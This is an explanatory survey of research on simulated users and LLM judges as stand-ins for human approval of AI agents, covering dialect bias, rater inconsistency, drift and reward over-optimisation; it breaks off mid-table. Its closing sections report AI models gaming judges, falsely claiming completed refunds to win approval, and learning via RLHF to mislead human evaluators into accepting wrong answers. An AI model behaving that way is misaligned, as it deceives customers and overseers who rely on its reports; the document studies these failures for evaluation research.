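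The simulator predicted results for White speakers of Standard American English much better than for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent passed 50.6 percent of the tasks with the first group, almost exactly the simulated rate, and 39.4 percent with the second. The simulator's average error across difficulty levels was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The difference in pass rates remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

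Among participants over 55, the gap in pass rates was 19 points, though that group included only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers. Among participants aged 18 to 34, pass rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly, ranging from 43 to 47 percent. The average error for the Indian participants was 18.9 points, the same as for young speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent could therefore meet a company's target in simulation and with one group of customers, but miss it by more than ten points with another.

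Changing the simulator's prompt reduced its error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, its average error fell by 4.9 points for African American Vernacular English speakers and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for Standard American English speakers. Giving the simulator an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6.

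Failures with simulated users can also mislead a developer about what to fix. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of the simulated failures but only 24 percent of the human ones. In 62 percent of the human failures, the customer was at fault, for example for misunderstanding the instructions or following only part of them. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's errors and might never learn how often it fails to help a confused customer.

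### Comparing several assistants

Both studies paired people with only one agent, so they can show whether a simulator gets the pass rate right, but not whether it would identify the better of two agents. Studies that give people several systems have produced more favourable results.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine AI assistants. In each conversation, the assistant either tutored the person on a maths problem or helped them write an email, a blog post or a story. People chose problems and topics that interested them, and afterwards rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each person in a new conversation with the same assistant, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the result.

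With a plain prompt, the simulated users were wordy and polite, much like those in τ-bench. Dou and colleagues therefore wrote a profile of each person based on the original conversation. The profile could cover what the person knew or wanted from the document, how they wrote, and how they interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. The table shows the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings for the plain prompt and for the best profile on each task. The middle column averages ratings over 27 groups, one for each combination of an assistant with a difficulty level or type of document.

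| Task and simulator | Single conversations | Averages for 27 groups | Averages for 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring, plain prompt | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Maths tutoring, profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Writing, plain prompt | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Writing, profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The profiles clearly improved the match for the 27 groups, and Dou and colleagues treat this improvement as their main result. A simulated maths conversation with a profile cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one, so a developer can afford many more simulated conversations.

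A more detailed user profile did not always help. For maths tutoring, a profile of how the person interacted gave a correlation of 0.77, but adding their knowledge and writing style reduced it to 0.65. The simulators whose messages most resembled people's also did not always give the ratings that best matched people's.

Each profile describes how a person behaved in the same conversation whose rating the simulator has to predict. A developer testing a new product would not have this information. If the person became frustrated with a poor tutor, the profile could record frustration as part of their style, and the simulated user might then be unhappy with the tutor for the same reason. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about the original conversation. Testing the profiles on the same people's conversations with a different assistant would show how much of it does.

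### Why averages are easier to compare than levels are to predict

The correlations for maths tutoring rise sharply from left to right in the table because averaging removes much of the variation between people. In 34 cases, two people worked with the same assistant on the same maths problem, and 56 percent of these pairs gave ratings more than one point apart. No simulator could match both people. The average over about 50 people is much more stable, and the reliability of such an average is

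$$R = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/n}$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the assistants' true average ratings, $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of individual ratings of one assistant, and $n$ is the number of conversations with each assistant.

Suppose $\sigma_b$ is 1 point and $\sigma_w$ is 2 points. A single rating then has a reliability of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20, while an average of 50 ratings has a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.08) = 0.93. If the simulated ratings vary as much as people's and independently of them, a simulator that knew every assistant's true average would have a correlation with people of only 0.20 on single conversations, but 0.93 on averages of 50 ratings per assistant.

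This advantage disappears when the assistants are nearly equal. If $\sigma_b$ is only 0.1 points, even an average of 50 ratings has a reliability of 0.11, so the order of the assistants is mostly luck. Most of the assistants were close in the writing tasks, where people's average ratings for seven of the nine were between 8.45 and 8.82, and only two small Microsoft models were clearly worse. The simulator with the full profile had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with people. The ordinary correlation, which gives more weight to large differences, was 0.93, but this was mainly because the simulator also rated the two small models lower, so it would be of little use to a developer choosing between two good assistants.

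Averaging doesn't remove a constant error, so a simulator can rank assistants well and still rate them all too high or too low. Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to test 18 assistants. GPT-4o mini got an average rating of 8.56 as a maths tutor, compared with 7.56 from people. The comparison is approximate because the problems were not identical, but a one-point error could change whether an assistant meets a minimum rating of 8 for release.

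### Interviewers and the people they interview

*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest favourable evidence for using simulated participants to compare averages. The study tested five AI interviewers, systems that ask people open questions for research, on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of AI at work. Each combination of interviewer and topic had 30 human participants, 450 in all. The same interviewers then questioned simulated participants.

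The simulation gives each participant a short description, six traits such as talkativeness and willingness to share private matters, and 200 invented memories. When the interviewer asks a question, a program retrieves the five memories that seem most relevant, with random errors to imitate forgetting, and a language model uses them to write the answer. This limits what a participant can say, whereas the simulated shoppers in τ-bench can always see all the details of their task.

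For each of 12 measures, Ivey and colleagues correlated the human and simulated averages across the 15 combinations. The correlations averaged 0.86, and ten of them were between 0.74 and 1, including those for how much relevant material the interviewer obtained and how many leading questions it asked. The result hardly depended on which model played the participants. Even models with as few as 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, averaged 0.83.

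The researchers finished designing the simulation before comparing it with the human studies, so they are less likely to have tuned it to match. The one exception was the mix of traits, which they estimated from the human participants' survey answers. A developer simulating a new group of people would have to estimate that mix some other way.

The two measures closest to human acceptance had weaker correlations, 0.60 for how comfortable participants felt and 0.67 for how they rated the experience overall. The simulation predicted lower ratings than people gave on both. For the other ten measures, which had high correlations, the researchers analysed human and simulated transcripts in the same way, mostly with the same LLM judge. For comfort and experience, they compared a judge's rating of the simulated transcript with real participants' own ratings. The results therefore suggest that the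 simulation predicts what happens in an interview better than how people feel about it.

The transcripts suggest one reason. Simulated participants who disliked a question tended to say so, for example "I don't really want to get into it", whereas people more often answered and then complained in the survey afterwards. The interviewers changed the subject when someone objected openly, so the simulation also made the interviewers look more sensitive to discomfort than they were with people. But it reproduced one cause of bad ratings well, since both people and simulated participants became annoyed when an interviewer kept repeating a question.

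### Decisions to rely on an answer or to object

People can accept an AI's work by using an answer without checking it. Rel-A.I., an earlier study, measured this by showing 50 people the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and asking whether they would rely on the complete answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the wording expressed strong, moderate or weak confidence, which gives 15 rates of reliance, one for each combination of subject and confidence level.

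Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave language models the same 90 questions as people. People relied on the AI 83 to 90 percent of the time when it sounded certain, 50 to 60 percent when it sounded moderately confident, and 6 to 15 percent when it sounded unsure. The reliance rates of one model, Qwen 72B, put the 15 conditions in nearly the same order as people's did (rank correlation 0.87), but were off by an average of 31 percentage points. When the AI sounded certain about a legal question, people relied on it 83 percent of the time and Qwen 72B did so 2 percent of the time.

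Even the good rank correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a model can rank the conditions well just by predicting more trust for "certain" than for "not sure". A rule that uses only the wording, and predicts the average human rate for each level of confidence, has a correlation of 0.94, although using the human averages gives it an advantage.

Differences between subjects are a harder test. Mistral Small, the most accurate model in the main comparison, misjudged them by an average of 8.3 points. Assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that a second human study of the same size would have been off by about 3.5. The effects of giving the simulated users varied personalities were again mixed. For Phi 3.5, a small Microsoft model, it cut the average error in the rates from 38 to 20 points but raised the error in the differences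 between subjects from 10 to 17.

These results are weak evidence about the best current simulators, because the models tested were all open models well behind the frontier, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The human data come from only 50 people, and Wang and Hu had to guess which questions had appeared with which wording.

Users also decide whether to object when an agent does something they dislike. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to teach agents lasting preferences, such as deleting temporary files before finishing. Each simulated user has a hidden profile of preferences, including conditions and exceptions, and corrects the agent when it breaks one. This idealises the user, since a real person may not object to a lapse, or may discover a preference only when an agent ignores it.

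The same researchers built a test from corrections that real people made during long coding sessions. It has 29 checks of whether an agent follows the preferences expressed in those corrections in a later task. Agents followed 42.5 percent of these preferences when they used Mem0, which stores and retrieves memories, and 70.1 percent when they had precise rules and a program that checked their work against those rules. In all six comparisons that used simulated users, TellOnce, the researchers' system for creating such rules, also broke fewer preferences than Mem0.

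The real and simulated corrections favour the same approach, though the tasks differed and the researchers prepared the rules for the real corrections in advance. But agents with Mem0 broke 57.5 percent of the real users' preferences, compared with between 34 and 96 percent of the simulated users', depending on the model and the benchmark. A developer could use the simulated users to judge with some confidence which approach is better, but not to predict how often real people would have to repeat themselves.

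### Which tests notice a bad simulator

Running a human study for every new simulator would defeat the purpose of simulating users, so researchers have developed cheaper scores for how realistic a simulator is. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether these scores detect simulators that would mislead a developer. They took real sessions in which people worked with an agent on products such as web apps and design files, and had GPT-5.6 Terra play the same users with other agents. They then repeated the simulations, deliberately adding one of ten faults each time, and checked whether each score went down.

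The simulators' faults included forgetting the user's requirements, switching language and stopping too early. Two others would directly distort approval. One simulator had instructions to favour a particular agent by excusing its errors and praising it more warmly, and another approved broken or incomplete work.

Sets of measures adapted from earlier research did poorly. The measures from SimulatorArena detected six of the ten faults, those from two other projects detected five and six, and the behavioural index from the 451-person study detected none. No earlier set detected the favouritism. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then proposed their own set, which detected all ten faults. They designed it after identifying the gaps in the others, so it still needs to be tested on faults they did not choose.

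A fault may affect only some conversations, so the researchers also tested sets that mixed faulty conversations with sound ones. The table shows how well the measures distinguished these mixed sets from entirely sound ones. A value of 1 means the sound set always scores higher, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the mixed set tends to score higher. Each row uses the best measure, chosen after the results were known.

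| Fault and measures | 10% faulty | 25% faulty | 50% faulty | 100% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent: new measures | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Favours one agent: earlier measures | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Approves broken work: new measures | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Approves broken work: earlier measures | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

A new measure detects favouritism in simulated users by ranking agents according to how those users reacted to them, then comparing this ranking with one from real users. Favouritism changes the ranking even when every message sounds natural. But the measure requires a trustworthy ranking from people for at least some agents, which developers often hope to avoid collecting.

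The best new measure for detecting simulated users who approve broken work compares how often simulated and real users report bugs, ask for changes or tell the agent to go on. It detected the fault perfectly when every conversation had it, but none of the new measures detected it when only half did. The best earlier measure compares writing style, which has no obvious connection with the quality of the work. In one of the earlier sets of measures, even the best scored 0.01 when every conversation was faulty, which means it almost always rated the simulators that approved broken work as better.

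A realism score can also rise when one fault in a simulator offsets another. The normal simulator sent more messages than real users did, so when Zhou, Hsu and colleagues made it stop too early, its conversations became more realistic in length. Several scores rose, even though the simulated user had less chance to inspect the work and ask for corrections.

The researchers also used their measures to compare six simulators without deliberate faults on 351 real sessions. The simulator from SimulatorArena came closest to real users' ranking of the agents, but the researchers' own simulator was better at imitating the users' behaviour and keeping to their goals.

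## Studies in which people rate the same thing again

Most comparisons between simulated raters and people use verdicts that each person gave only once. If a customer would accept a refund on Monday but reject the same refund on Thursday, a simulated rater that gives Monday's verdict both times will be wrong on Thursday. Researchers can measure how often people change their verdicts only by asking them to rate the same thing again.

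Suppose a customer gives an agent's reply 8 out of 10, and three weeks later gives the identical reply 6. The difference may be rater noise, in which case a third rating could just as easily be 8 again. Or the reply may have looked good the first time because it followed a terrible one. This kind of rater inconsistency has a cause, so it would recur whenever the reply followed a terrible one. The customer may also have used a better agent in the meantime and become stricter. After such a standard shift, further ratings would stay close to 6.

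Two ratings from one customer can't show which explanation is right. The table gives the study design that tests for each.

| Explanation | Study design | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Rater noise | People rate identical items again under the same conditions | Ratings change in both directions, and the changes average about zero |
| Inconsistency with a cause | People rate the same items with different wording, order or surroundings | One version gets higher ratings on average |
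| Standard shift | People rate unchanged anchor items in several rounds | The average moves and stays at its new level |

Even these designs can miss changes that cancel out across raters. If half the raters become stricter and half become more lenient, the average stays the same, and the differences between two rounds look like noise. A third round would help, because after a lasting change it should resemble the second round more than the first. Effects of wording can also cancel out if they differ from person to person. To detect them, researchers have to compare reworded items with exact repeats and check whether rewording makes ratings vary more.

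### Identical replies and reworded requests

In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost random answers, as if they had no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this often happens when people rate AI outputs too. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training language models on such ratings.

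One study looked for inconsistencies in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. The study counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person rated two similar items at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent. A further check of a much larger pool of PRISM pairs found a rate of about 55 percent.

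None of these figures measures how often people contradict themselves. The researchers matched PRISM pairs by the similarity of the prompts. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses, and people who score two different responses differently aren't contradicting themselves. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers themselves judged that in four of these pairs one request was more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 supposedly inconsistent cases, people agreed with the researchers and rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher.

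The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are better evidence. Across these pairs, 29 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30.

| Subject of both requests | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Ratings over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
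| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, many people changed their ratings a lot, but the averages are almost equal. The changes look like noise, or wording effects that differ between people. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and adding more raters would not remove that difference. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0. But the two versions may not be fully equivalent, since the first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly and the second how to maximise power output. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so it is also unclear how much the ratings would have differed without rewording.

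Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the combined verdict. They used another measure, which compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. The half of the raters with less variation within themes rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. The paper's summary describes this gap as the effect of removing the inconsistent raters, but removing half the raters would move the overall average by only about half that.

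The researchers also simulated panels of five raters who decide by majority whether a request is harmful. Their main result is that leaving out the less consistent raters changes the verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. The appendix instead gives counts, with the verdict changing on 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did.

This shows that the majority verdict depends on who is on the panel. It doesn't show that people who contradict themselves are more lenient, because the measure of inconsistency doesn't involve rating anything twice. Someone who sees a large difference between a mild privacy request and a serious one will give more varied ratings within that theme and count as inconsistent, but may be the more careful rater.

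PRISM contains some exact repeats, in which a person rated the same model's identical response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which two such scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as ratings without any real preference, mostly of greetings, thanks and simple facts. In another 14, they thought people had formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.

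These classifications are the researchers' interpretations of the content, since nobody asked the raters why their scores had changed. The scores also come from conversations, so the same reply may have suited one conversation better than another. The 44 cases include only large changes, so they show how far apart two ratings can be but not how often ratings differ that much.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons between two responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent (34 of 46) if they had first called the response much better, and 59 percent (17 of 29) if they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to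 chance, though it makes sense that strong preferences would be steadier. Not every change was a reversal, because participants could also switch to "about the same".

Retest rates help show how much of a simulated rater's error comes from human instability. The same study tested an LLM judge only on strong preferences, and the judge agreed with users 59.6 percent of the time. In the earlier model of random slips, a judge that knew people's stable preferences would agree with their choices about 85 percent of the time, even if people repeated their own choices only about 74 percent of the time. Human instability can therefore explain only part of the judge's disagreement with users.

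### Sixty-three researchers and an unchanged idea

None of these studies can detect a standard shift, because they don't track a group's average rating of unchanged items over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tracked this average among 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. Each participant rated seven research ideas in each of two waves, usually about three weeks apart. Six ideas came from a system based on GPT-4o. The seventh, the control idea, came from someone else's recent paper in the participant's field and was the same in both waves. Participants didn't know that an idea would return, and all the ideas had the same format.

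Participants rated each idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. The main evidence about drift comes from only 126 of the 7,938 ratings, the pairs of overall scores that the 63 participants each gave to a control idea.

The retest reliability of the overall scores was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.76), where 1 means everyone repeated their score exactly and 0 means the first score does not help predict the second. A single participant's score had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the change was more than measurement error. Reliability was about 0.6 for originality but only 0.28 for clarity. Removing up to four participants with unusual changes raised the reliability of the overall scores to as much as 0.74.

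Even a reliability of 0.59 may overstate how consistently one researcher can tell a good idea from a bad one. Each participant had a different control idea, so part of that reliability comes from some participants being consistently stricter than others.

The average score for the control idea rose by 0.44 points, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.12 points to a rise of 1.01, so there may have been no average shift. The researchers repeated the analysis with seven other rules for removing outliers. The average rose by 0.31 to 0.48 points under these rules, but the rise was significant under only one of them. Another 24 participants rated all seven of their ideas twice, and their scores rose by 0.13 points, which was not significant either.

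The weights people gave the eight criteria seemed more stable. Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly each criterion influenced the overall score and found no significant change between the waves. They may have missed small changes, and one change came fairly close to significance. If the weights are stable, a simulated rater that has learned them can still rank ideas correctly after people become stricter or more lenient overall.

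Between the waves, the researchers tuned an LLM judge to the first-wave ratings of 41 faculty members. The judge then chose six ideas for each participant from the same pool of 100 as the first six. Participants rated the new selection 0.29 points higher than the old one, but their ratings of the unchanged control idea rose even more. After the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the control idea, the new selection scored 0.16 points lower than the old one. A developer would normally report the uncorrected gain as an improvement.

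They conclude that the apparent gain from tuning wasn't real. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because the confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45. The true effect of the tuning could therefore be zero, a loss, or the full gain of 0.29 points. The correction is very noisy because it relies on one repeated idea per person. At this level of noise, a study would need roughly 550 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain of 0.29.

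The correction may also subtract too much. It assumes that a participant who rates the control idea higher the second time has become equally generous towards the AI's ideas. But a familiar idea may seem better because the participant has already worked to understand it, and more than half of the AI ideas in the second wave were new. The two selections also shared 2.8 of their six ideas on average, so tuning could not have changed the average score much. Without the shared ideas, the gain was 0.57 points before the correction and 0.12 after it, and the corrected gain was again not significant.

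The claim in the paper's title is therefore only partly supported. The study shows that researchers often give the same idea a noticeably different score a few weeks later. "Drift" suggests that their standards moved, which neither the control ideas nor the 24 additional participants clearly show. Individual participants may have changed their standards in opposite directions, but with only two waves this can't be distinguished from noise. The number of days between the waves didn't predict higher or lower scores, but a better test for individual drift would be whether changes in either direction get larger with time.

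The study's firmest lesson is about method. Without the control idea, the researchers would have had no reason to doubt the gain of 0.29.

### Standards that people form while grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people may still be working out their standard when they give their first rating, whereas the control-idea method assumes they already have one. Nine practitioners with experience of language models used EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks for AI outputs, on an example system that picks out well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, the participants edited them and graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool then selected the checks that best matched their grades.

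Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered what their criteria were as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants, for example, first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the entries were proper nouns. Another said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," when unsure whether the system should list "Nike" for a tweet that contained only the hashtag #Nike.

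A developer who writes a rubric for an LLM judge before anyone has graded outputs may therefore be fixing a standard that nobody holds yet. The standard people eventually adopt may also depend on which outputs they see. If the system had listed only proper nouns, those two participants would have had no reason to relax their rule.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria settle after an hour or two of grading, because each new kind of output can raise a new question, as new cases do in court. Their study can't show whether criteria settle, because its nine participants used the tool for at most 40 minutes and were not asked to grade the same outputs again weeks later.

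In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied the same process with ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers) and ten lay users. Participants wrote criteria for answers to requests such as one for a weight-loss plan. They wrote a first set after reading only the request, then revised or added to it after reading answers from three models.

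Some of the later criteria were clear improvements. When one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, the dietitian added a rule against them. Others seemed to come from whatever the answers contained. Experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting before they saw answers, but afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 in nutrition and 1.8 in mathematics. They may have cared about formatting all along but not thought of it at first. Szymanski and colleagues also raise the possibility of overfitting, in which people adjust their standard to the outputs in front of them. The researchers worry about this more with experts, whose first criteria came from professional knowledge.

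### How much a production score depends on the reviewer

A company that monitors an AI system for months has a further problem because its reviewers change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent called Zara conducted between March and August 2026. Reviewers scored the recordings in 14 batches on nine aspects, such as delays, freezes and the structure of the conversation. Reviewer A scored part of every batch. Reviewer B joined in late May and scored about half of each later batch.

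Reviewer B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A's in the same batches. Batch date explained only 1.4 percent of the variation in scores, while date and reviewer together explained 16.2 percent, so the reviewer was a much better predictor of an interview's score than the date.

Between early May and early August, the average raw score rose by 0.13 standard deviations. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who had done the scoring, the rise was 0.48. The agent had apparently improved, but the raw scores understated this because a stricter reviewer had taken over half of the work at the same time. Reviewer A's scores alone also show a clear upward trend.

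B was 1.4 standard deviations stricter than A about delays, but the two largely agreed on whether the video had frozen. People seem to differ more when they have to decide how long a pause is too long than when they only have to notice an event. B was also more lenient than A about critical failures, reporting them less often, so the company could not have fixed this by adding a constant to all of B's scores.

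A and B scored different recordings from the same batches, so the comparison is fair only if neither of them got harder interviews. The difference between their scores also ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, which is more than chance would easily explain, so at least one of them must have changed a little relative to the other. If both had become more lenient together, the adjusted scores would have risen even if the agent hadn't improved. Zhang and Esposito had to assume that this didn't happen. The company could test this by mixing some old recordings into the new batches.

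A new version of an LLM judge can distort a trend the same way a new reviewer can, so Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each version as a separate rater.

### Whether a changed verdict is an error

A second rating can show that a person's verdict has changed, but not which verdict was better. A customer who finds on a bank statement that most of the refund is missing has good reason to change from approval to rejection. A reviewer who rejects a patch in the morning and approves it at the end of a long day is probably just tired, but a study would record one changed verdict in both cases.

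Consistent verdicts aren't always good ones either. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants twice gave an output a bad grade that they didn't believe it deserved, just to match their earlier grades. Several others wanted to correct earlier grades, which suggests they trusted their later standard more. Their retest agreement would have been lower because they had learned something.

The reason for a change matters more than its size. A change is probably an improvement if people made it after getting relevant information and would stand by the new verdict when shown both verdicts. It is more likely an error if the verdict depends on the order of the items or on irrelevant wording, and people can't defend the difference. Many cases lie in between. The participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict for the task, or they may have got used to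 a mediocre system.

The behaviour a simulated rater should imitate therefore depends on what the developer wants to predict. If the developer wants to know which replies customers will accept in the app, the rater should reproduce the effects of order and wording, because these will affect real customers too. It should ignore those effects when predicting what customers would still endorse after checking their accounts, and use the information they would find there. Random noise is worth imitating when simulating training on human labels, because Dubois and colleagues found that it changes the result, but there is no reason to add it to a judge that checks individual refunds.

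A developer can't make these distinctions from single ratings. An LLM judge tuned to such ratings may learn people's stable preferences along with the effects of the wording they happened to see, and it will keep applying the standards people held in the month they gave the ratings. Repeated ratings of even a small sample would show the developer how much of the data is stable.

People revise their rubrics as they read more outputs, but a judge allowed to do the same may add different kinds of criteria. Szymanski and colleagues gave five language models the same task as their human participants. After reading the answers, people often added criteria about what was wrong or missing, whereas the models mostly turned what was already there into criteria. For example, one dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", while a model added a criterion that answers should explain how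 it relates to refined grains. A judge that revised its rubric as these models did would increasingly approve whatever the system already does. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old and had only minimal instructions, so current ones may do better.

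## Experiments that train models to win approval

Developers often train a system on the same simulated rater they use to measure it, and the system can change to suit that rater. A rater that predicted human acceptance well before the training may predict it badly afterwards, even though the rater has stayed the same.

Suppose a customer-service agent handles 100 refund requests. It gets 80 right, and both the simulated rater and the customers approve. It fails on the other 20. In 19 of these cases it admits the failure, and both reject its work. In the last case it falsely tells the customer that the refund has gone through. The rater can't see the company's accounts and approves, but the customer rejects the result when no money arrives. The rater agrees with customers 99 percent of the time, and its approval rate of 81 percent is only one point above theirs.

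A developer now trains the agent to win the rater's approval. The rater always approves a false claim and never an admitted failure, so the agent learns to make the false claim in all 20 cases. The approval rate rises to 100 percent, but customers still accept 80 percent of the work. The rater's specificity falls from 0.95 to zero. A validation study before training would have contained only one example of the rater approving a false claim.

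Purely random error does less harm. If a score is the sum of an output's true quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero, then outputs with a score of $s$ have an average quality of

$$E[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

When the error varies as much as quality does, an output that scores 3 points above average can be expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. Picking higher-scoring outputs still improves quality in this model, but by less than it raises the score. Quality falls only if the rater makes some other kind of error, such as consistently preferring something that makes the work worse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore splits an LLM judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking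 as training that builds up the bias. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions an early example in which models fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

### The over-optimisation curve

The formula for random error comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which also reports what happens in practice. The researchers needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection (the method AlpacaFarm used with 1,024 answers).

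The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. The constant $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ is the rate at which it wears off. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training labels led to higher gold scores.

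*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "over-optimisation" only for the part of the curve where the true score falls as the proxy score rises. Random error of the kind described above can't produce this fall, so the proxies must also have had another kind of error.

The gold rater was itself a model, so the curve does not measure human acceptance. The rater was also idealised, in that it always chose the answer it scored higher. The experiment therefore shows how one model's approval diverges from another's, but not how much optimisation people would tolerate. Dubois and colleagues saw human approval rise and then fall in their AlpacaFarm experiments, which is some direct evidence that it follows a similar course.

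*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with LLM judges and found a further weakness in using a model as the gold rater. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the gold rater, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller judges to imitate its scores. Only some of these judges reasoned before giving a score. After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less than before in how well they agreed with the gold rater on fixed outputs, but they had very different effects when used in training.

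Models trained on judges without reasoning showed the familiar rise and fall in gold score. Models trained on reasoning judges reached very high gold scores, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned a formula that earned high scores from LLM judges without doing what the user had asked. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time on a creative-writing benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. If the gold rater is a model, a gold score that never falls is therefore weak evidence that people would be satisfied.

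### When people approve wrong answers

Replacing the gold rater with real people doesn't fully solve the problem, because training can exploit their errors too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known correct answers. In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a little under 4,000 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, too little time to read the whole passage carefully. In the second, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

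The 35 evaluators for the first task were experienced readers, and the 10 for the second were students who knew the programming language. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model once with a reward model that imitated human verdicts on similar arguments, and once with one based on general chatbot preferences.

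| Task and training signal | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
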